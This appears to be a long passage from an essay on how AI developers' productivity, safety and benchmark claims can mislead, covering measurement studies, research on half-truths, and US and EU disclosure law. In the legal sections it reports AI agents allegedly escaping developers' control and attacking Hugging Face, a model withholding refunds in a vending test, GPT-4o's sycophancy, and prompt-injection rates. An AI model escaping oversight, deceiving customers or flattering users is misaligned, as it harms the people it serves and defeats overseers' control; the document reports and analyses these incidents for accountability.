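Some developers in the trial also never finished tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others lost track of their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believed the selection had increased "primarily" because developers now expected more from AI. It pointed out that it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. "Primarily" is a little strong by the standards for causal claims,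 but METR did disclose the pay cut as another likely cause.

METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that has the opposite bias to the trial. A language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. The researcher who ran the analysis treated this as a soft upper bound and believed the true gain was substantially lower. The records include only tasks for which people had chosen to use AI, which biases the estimates upward, whereas the trial tended to lose the tasks on which AI helps most.

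### Eight times as much code

Companies can count output without asking employees to estimate it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The opening of the same article instead compares the present with 2021 to 2025. That period includes a year in which AI was already raising output, so the two statements can both be right only if the figures are loosely rounded.

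Anthropic said its staff produce more code "simply because they're using AI systems to write more code". It had no comparison group, but output was flat for four years and then climbed as Claude became able to run code and work on its own. Kwa puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Hiring or better management could hardly produce such a jump, so AI is almost certainly the main cause of the extra lines of code, though this doesn't show how much they are worth.

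Anthropic reports that more than 80% of the merged code came from Claude. If the total is eight times what it was before, the remainder could still be up to 1.6 times the old total. Engineers are unlikely to be writing 60% more code themselves while also directing Claude. Anthropic says that its tracing has gaps and that the remainder includes automatically generated code, which probably explains the high figure. If so, the total includes a good deal of automatically generated code.

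The percentage also depends on which code counts. Anthropic's chief executive claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged at the time, and that the share would approach 90% only if it included code such as scripts that someone runs once. Anthropic now reports both measures separately.

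Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise in code would mean for a researcher's total output. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output then rises by a factor M while everything else stays the same, a standard economic model gives a total gain of

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If coding takes half the time, the eightfold rise gives a gain of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa found that this gain hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes. It changes much more with the share of time spent on coding, which Kwa set at half throughout. If that share were a third, the eightfold rise would give a twofold gain.

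AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the middle estimate, 1.83, gives about 4.4. With this adjustment, a version of the model where AI helps less with important code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, well below both the eightfold rise and the staff's fourfold guess.

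Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks in the most open-ended group in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude graded the sessions, counting one as successful if Claude had clearly done the job without needing correction. The rate could rise even if Claude had not improved, because staff gave it easier tasks or checked its work less closely. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move the figure in the short term.

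Anthropic was more careful in a test of research judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. Because these were the researchers' weak moments, that figure alone would overstate the model's judgement. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

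### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company studied by He and colleagues told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company would measure output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has accepted. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The order itself could have contributed to this increase, because people usually produce more of something when they know their employer is counting it, but an AI vendor could easily attribute the whole doubling to AI.

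He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using AI in different months. They compared each developer's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. If new users' output rises by 40% while their coworkers' rises by 10%, the difference of 30 percentage points is a better estimate of AI's effect than the 40%.

| Comparison | Output compared with before |
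| --- | --- |
| Average per developer, without adjustment | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after AI, allowing for the order | 1.72 times |
| The same, allowing for everything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 times |

He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. On a logarithmic scale, that is just over half of the unadjusted doubling, so the claim "primarily due to AI" would be borderline. Two stricter methods, which average over the whole period after adoption, give gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither gain is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

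The evidence against the order as the direct cause is better. Output rose by only about 10% at the date of the order. Each developer's output rose when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Still, the order pushed many people to start using AI, and without AI it might have achieved little, so it is accurate to attribute much of the same gain to each.

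The study's data can't show that a particular model raised output, because they can't separate the effect of a new model from a general rise in the use of AI. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both came out during the study, and output rose after each release. He and colleagues checked whether the new models explained the increases by inventing a release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The invented release seemed to raise output as much as the real ones did.

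The count also did not reflect a change in how the company checked its code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but subtler defects could take longer to appear.

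*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests across 224 organisations that work on AI, and that the rate for those written with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. There was no such gap between pull requests by the same author in the same month. The overall gap may therefore reflect who uses AI and for what kind of change, in addition to any tendency to approve AI's work without review.

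The company was also close to an ideal customer, with many new projects and no limit on spending. Its monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. He and colleagues consider their results an upper limit on what a typical company could expect.

### From code to released software

More code is useful only if it leads to something people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who took up AI tools with similar developers and compared their later activity. Tools that complete code as the user types raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

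The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz reports a wider gap from the same study, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. A company could describe its tool's effect with any of these numbers, most of which would sound impressive.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, meaning work that faster coding can't replace. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value of 1 would mean the two could replace each other fairly easily, and 0 would mean they couldn't at all.

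The study found a moderate rise in new apps on four large app marketplaces but no rise in total use. Total use is a demanding test of value, perhaps too demanding, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace a worse one without increasing the total. The matching also has limits. A developer may adopt an AI tool because a big project is about to start, and the project would increase the amount of code even if the tool had no effect.

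### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). No trial randomly assigned journeys to Waymo's cars or human drivers, so the figure depends on how Waymo worked out the crash rate for human drivers.

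Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo described the method in a 2025 paper covering the first 56.7 million miles. They took human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates, and left out freeways. These restrictions matter because crash rates differ greatly between cities and types of road. The researchers also raised the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, because Waymo must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police.

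If the 82% uses the same correction, removing it would lower the figure only to about 74%, so an error in that estimate can't explain the result. But the comparison is with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober professional in a new car would do better, and some of Waymo's advantage may come from its vehicles and its choice of when and where to operate. There is good evidence that Waymo's service has far fewer injury crashes than ordinary driving in the same places, but showing that its software drives five times as safely as a careful person would require a different comparison.

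On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets.

These events don't refute the 82%, because they happened after the period it covers and would not have counted anyway, since the measure includes only crashes that injure someone. But because the measure leaves out events like these, the 82% gives little reassurance about freeways. It also comes mainly from city streets, so it can't show how the cars handle a closed road at freeway speed. Waymo's cars share their software, so a situation that confuses one may confuse many, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes.

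### ChatGPT and people in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to improve how ChatGPT answers people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the AI. It estimated that the updated model's answers in live use fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often than before. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

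OpenAI compared the new model with the old one, so it had a baseline, and some of the evidence came from real conversations. Experts graded answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Their grading can't confirm the 65% to 80% figure, because it used different conversations and a different older model, but it also shows an improvement. The experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for an undesirable answer is somewhat uncertain.

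OpenAI measured the quality of ChatGPT's answers, not what happened to the people who received them. An answer can follow every guideline and still fail to persuade someone to call for help. Users' ratings would be a poor substitute for data on outcomes, since user approval had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic earlier that year. The figures support the claim that ChatGPT gave better answers by OpenAI's standards, but they don't show that harm fell by 65% to 80%.

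When OpenAI next introduces such a safeguard, it could get better evidence of its effect by choosing at random which users receive it first. Companies often release updates in stages, so this would be easier to defend than withholding a finished safeguard from people in crisis. Before everyone has the update, OpenAI could compare how often people in each group return in a worse state or follow a link to a crisis line.

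## How can a report mislead when every sentence in it is true?

A developer can publish correct figures, make no false statement, and still lead readers to expect the wrong things of its model. Suppose it tests its models on fixing bugs in old software projects. The old model fixes 60% of them and the new one fixes 72%. Training the new model to plan its work added 3 of the 12 points. The other 9 came from bugs whose repairs the model found in the projects' saved history, which the testers had forgotten to remove. The developer knows this and could describe the gain in several ways:

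| What the developer writes | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- |
| "The gain was primarily due to better planning." | False |
| "Training in planning helped our new model fix 72% of bugs, up from 60%." | Half-truth |
| "Our new model fixed 72% of bugs, up from 60%." | Silence about the cause |
| "Training in planning added 3 points. The other 9 came from repairs the model found in the projects' saved history." | Full account |

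A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because the writer left out a fact. The law treats half-truths and silence differently, but the two can be hard to tell apart in AI developers' reports, since a score on a chart headed "bug fixing" already suggests that the model worked out the repairs.

A customer might have 1,000 new bugs a year, similar in difficulty to those in the test. Nobody has fixed these bugs yet, so the model can't find the repairs in the saved history. The customer would expect the new model to fix 120 more bugs a year than the old one after reading the half-truth, but only 30 more after reading the full account.

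### Why readers fill the gap

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that when people interpret a statement, they assume the speaker is trying to be helpful and has given them as much information as they need. A reader who assumes this of a developer will take the cause the developer names to be the main one and, if the developer mentions no others, will conclude that none were worth mentioning.

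Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein came close to measuring this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some mechanics saw a version with three of the main branches missing. These mechanics should have assigned all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only about half. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

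The mechanics had to assign the remaining failures to something, so they attributed them to the causes still on the diagram. If the missing branches caused 40 of the 100 failures, the mechanics would have attributed about 20 of those 40 to the wrong causes. A developer that leaves a driver off its list can expect readers to overestimate the effects of the listed drivers in the same way.

A report can mislead by leaving out bad results if readers don't treat the omission as a bad sign. In theory, if readers assumed the worst about anything withheld, a company with a slightly better result than the worst would gain by publishing it, the next-worst company would follow, and eventually almost every company would disclose. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people are this suspicious, using a simple game in which senders knew a fact and could reveal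 it, and receivers had to guess it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of AI reports seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out later why a score went up.

### Experiments on misleading truths

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues compared misleading truths with lies. They had 80 students each play a landowner and negotiate face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth most to someone who would develop it commercially, which the buyer planned to do. All the sellers knew about the buyer was that he or she ran a residential development firm. When the sellers asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others gave a true but misleading answer, such as "We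 have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated once the truth was out (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading truth worked about as well as the lie, and none of the differences between the two was statistically significant. But no buyer in the experiment avoided the subject, and the sellers might have guessed residential use anyway, given the firm's business. The results therefore can't show how much more effective a misleading truth is than silence.

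Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, later faced accusations of faking data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of the other four authors state that she did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

Rogers and colleagues also found that people were more willing to mislead with a true statement than to lie. They asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. 55% lied when the alternative to the truth was a lie, and 71% chose to mislead when the alternative was a misleading true statement, even though this gave only a 60% chance of a sale, compared with 80% for the lie.

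Medical papers are a closer parallel to system cards because they are technical documents read by professionals. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) collected abstracts of cancer trials whose conclusions made the treatment sound effective, even though it had shown no significant benefit on the main measure. They rewrote the abstracts without the slant and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the slant included leaving out safety data, reporting the main result incompletely, and picking out secondary results that happened to be significant.

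Clinicians who read a slanted abstract rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for those who read a plain one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be tiny or quite large. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news* found a larger effect among 900 readers of news stories. In one of the trials, which used stories about pre-clinical research, readers of slanted stories rated the chance of benefit at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for readers of plain ones.

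A Japanese trial suggests that clearly reporting the main result can help prevent an overstated conclusion from misleading readers. The researchers gave primary care doctors abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion, all of which clearly reported the main result. The two groups' ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by only 0.07 points, and the confidence interval, from −0.28 to 0.42, excludes an effect as large as the 0.71 that Boutron and colleagues measured. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors and abstracts were different, but the finding is consistent with the idea that omitting the main result misleads readers more than overstating the conclusion does.

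A carefully worded report can still mislead, because readers often infer causes from statements of association. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, showed people sentences about invented things, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben". When people had to choose which caused the other, 87% chose the first. When they could also answer that a third factor explained the link, most still read such sentences causally, though 47% did when the wording was just "is associated with".

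*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that readers don't consistently distinguish phrases like "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". So when a developer accurately writes "the score rose after we introduced X", many readers will take it to mean "because of X". Naming the other things that changed at the same time should help more than softening the verb.

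None of these experiments used an AI report. Even in medicine, researchers have studied slanted writing much more than its effect on readers. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* found that only 2 of 35 reports on the subject had examined that effect. The experiments make it likely that omissions in a system card mislead people, but they can't show by how much.

### Summaries, launch posts and footnotes

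A developer can disclose a fact in a 300-page system card where most readers will never see it. The Norwegian reviewers at CAISS objected to declines in safety that Anthropic had reported under a reassuring headline. A summary can also make a model look worse than the evidence does. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasiveness as a "Medium" risk. In the detailed results, text had only marginally crossed from low to medium, and voice was low. Readers are more likely to remember and repeat the label than the qualification.

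Samadi also warns about results that a developer measures with its safeguards on. If a summary gives only those results, readers may credit the model with safety that comes partly from the filters and monitoring around it. That would matter to a company that builds a product on the model without the same protection. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported how often prompt injections succeeded both with and without safeguards, so such a company could find the figure without them.

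The gap between the launch post and the card can be wider. Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's Vending-Bench profit in the launch post and its misconduct in the card. The launch post is also what journalists are most likely to use. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. For studies that had found only correlations, 33% of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

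Part of that gap may have another cause, such as a researcher who exaggerates to the press office and again in interviews. In a later randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, researchers suggested changes to press releases to make their causal wording fit the evidence. The wording was suitable in 56% of news headlines with the suggestions and 52% without. For the stories' main claims, the shares were 62% and 60%, which is not a significant difference. These figures understate the effect of better wording, because some writers rejected the suggestions and some press releases in the comparison group were already sound. But they give little reason to think that better press releases would remove most exaggeration from the news.

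Launch posts can also mislead through a true comparison. When Google announced PaLM, it said the model beat all publicly available models on many language tasks. On the MMLU questions, PaLM scored 69.6% and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%. Yet Chan reports that people now generally consider PaLM the worse model for most uses. It was weaker at coding and mathematics, and it often did worse when asked to reason step by step. A buyer who relied on the overall score would have missed these differences, which mattered most in practice.

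Even a footnote can leave out the fact a reader needs. When Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with an old version of GPT-4, a footnote mentioned that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan read the researchers' code and found that they had simply tested the newer GPT-4 Turbo. He still thought Opus was slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right even though its comparison was out of date.

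### Which omissions matter?

No developer can list everything that contributed to a score, and trying to would bury the important factors among hundreds of trivial ones. The most useful test for including a factor is whether knowing about it would change a reader's decision or prediction.

The customer with 1,000 bugs shows how this works. Suppose the new model costs an extra $6,000 a year and each additional repair is worth $100. The customer needs 60 more repairs a year to break even, or a gain of 6 percentage points. Let G be the gain the report leads the customer to expect, s the part of it that comes from the omitted shortcut, and b the gain needed to break even. The omission leads the customer to make a bad purchase if

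$$G - s < b \le G$$

Here G is 12, s is 9 and b is 6, so the customer pays $6,000 for a model that will bring in $3,000 a year. If the shortcut had added only 2 points, the customer would still have been right to buy. The developer doesn't know each customer's b, but the larger s is, the more customers the omission will mislead.

How much a cause contributed to a gain doesn't always show how much it matters. If a model improved mainly because its developer used more computing power, a customer can expect the improvement to carry over to their own use and doesn't need to know the cause. Someone forecasting AI progress needs to know it, because computing power may not keep growing at the same rate. A harmful cause can matter even if it adds almost nothing to the score. Unpaid refunds probably explain little of Opus 4.6's Vending-Bench profit, but a shop owner would want to know about them before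 giving the model access to customers' money.

Expert readers may already discount what AI developers tell them, but they may also discount claims that are sound. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the Japanese trial in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*. Of the doctors who had led clinical research, 67% gave an overstated conclusion a low score for validity, compared with 49% of the others. But half of these experienced doctors also gave a low score to a sound conclusion, compared with 40% of the others. They were somewhat better at telling the two apart, but also more suspicious of both. If readers of AI reports behave similarly, a developer that discloses everything will lose some of the credit it deserves because other developers leave things out.

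Omissions are often innocent. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* suggests that most exaggeration in press releases comes from trying to be striking, clear and accessible, and the same may be true of launch posts. The test doesn't depend on motive, because the customer loses the same $3,000 whether or not the omission was deliberate. Adding a caveat also doesn't seem to reduce coverage much. In the study by Sumner and colleagues, 69% of press releases with a caveat about cause led to news coverage, compared with 51% of those without one. Few releases had caveats, though, and the difference could be due to chance.

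Protecting trade secrets or withholding dangerous methods is a better reason for leaving something out. But a forecaster can use the size of a method's effect without knowing how the method works. If a developer wrote that a method it won't describe accounts for about half of a gain, readers would know not to credit the whole gain to the causes it does name. METR did part of this when it published a researcher's preferred explanation as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so readers could see that the proposed cause wasn't AI.

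Developers also can't disclose drivers they don't know about. Anthropic allowed for this in April 2026 when it called human research the "identifiable" driver of its faster progress. The word is accurate, but readers may not give it enough weight, since even mechanics who were shown a branch marked "all other problems" underestimated how much belonged in it. An estimate of how much of the acceleration remained unexplained, if Anthropic had one, would have been harder to overlook.

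## When is a misleading report unlawful?

None of the main laws on AI reporting mentions causal claims. But a developer that gives a false or untested reason for a result can still break a rule against misleading statements, depending on what the statement was about, who relied on it and what the developer knew. Two laws written for the makers of the largest models are in force as of December 2026: California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. A third, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Older consumer and investor protection laws cover much more of what developers publish because they aren't limited to extreme risks.

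### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its own safety framework. Because the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a statement that is true but leaves out important facts could violate it.

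SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a false explanation of why a model fixes more bugs, or most of the benchmark claims in launch posts.

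The ban on misleading statements about the framework may cover some causal claims. When a threshold depends on what caused an advance, a statement about the cause is also a statement about how the company applied its framework. For example, Anthropic's conclusion in April 2026 that it had not reached its research-speed threshold depended on crediting the advances to human researchers.

SB 53 exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but it doesn't specify how much testing a reasonable company would do before naming a cause. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the bill's late changes, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

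The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The law also prohibits smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large ones.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators when it releases a new model. It can do this in a system card, and it doesn't have to explain why the results changed. It may remove trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the full version for five years.

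### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", a rating it had never given a model before. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent a model with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

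OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the framework ambiguous.

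The good-faith exception would only partly protect OpenAI. It covers statements, so it could defeat a charge that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance. But failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation that the exception doesn't cover. If the framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading of it would be no defense under SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

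### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make detailed rules. That office could eventually ask for more than California does, including evidence for causal claims.

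The amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two laws now have the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, and that the amendments cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The attorney general enforces the law, and members of the public can't sue under it.

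An earlier version also barred developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in the documents it required, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Davis Polk describes a ban on false or misleading statements and doesn't mention omissions, so the ban on omissions may have been removed. The difference would matter most to a developer that left a bad result out of a published risk assessment but said nothing that contradicted it.

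Both state laws face federal opposition. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

### Model reports in the European Union

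The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, considers the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the closest counterpart to SB 53. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The EU act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

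A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

Signatories send a model report to the Commission's AI Office, normally before they release the model in the EU. The report must describe how the model and its training differ from the company's earlier models. It must also justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state what would make that justification fail. A developer that cites better safety training as a reason the risks are acceptable would therefore have to defend that reasoning to the AI Office. It wouldn't have to explain a gain in coding ability that didn't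 affect the risks. The public might see only a summary of the report.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, intentionally or through negligence. A developer can therefore be fined for leaving something out even if nothing it wrote was false.

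### Accuracy claims and consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This rule is especially useful against untested causal claims, because the FTC can show that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim without having to prove the claim false.

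The FTC applied this approach to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the tool was only 53% accurate on general content in independent testing, close to the 50% that guessing would score if half the texts were written by AI. Workado also claimed to have trained the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, to make it more accurate for ordinary users. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to work well only on academic writing, so Workado had misdescribed both the tool's accuracy and the reason for it.

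Workado agreed to stop making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, to keep the evidence for any claims it does make, and to notify customers of the settlement. It didn't have to pay a fine.

States have similar laws. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose product summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the Texas attorney general said this was probably inaccurate. The settlement requires Pieces to explain what any such measure means and how the company calculated it. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

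A hospital could use those disclosures to check whether the claim was plausible. If the rate is per summary, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. It would need far fewer summaries if the rate is per sentence. A hospital would also want to know who checked the summaries and how "severe" was defined.

A much larger case began on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. That law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

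The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The count is OpenAI's own, and not all of the incidents are confirmed cyberattacks. If the state can prove that OpenAI gave these assurances while withholding most of the incidents, it can challenge the assurances as half-truths, in addition to challenging the failure to disclose.

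OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It added that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The same counting method could lead to very large penalties for a false claim in a widely read launch post.

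A developer might argue that its system card is scientific or political speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court rejected a similar argument from Nike about its public statements on conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike was describing its own business to potential customers in order to sell its products. A launch post fits that description well, but a long technical card fits it less well unless the company also uses the card to win customers.

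Other cases challenge what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and the state's attorney general accused it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. That month, 42 state attorneys general demanded documents on subjects including sycophancy, as Lyn (2026) reports in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. In July, a California business owner sued over defective confidentiality agreements, claiming that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable legal and business advice, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026).

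### What changes when a developer sells shares

Investors have separate protection under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. It bars false statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and investors complained that it hadn't disclosed how badly a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel could hurt the business. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

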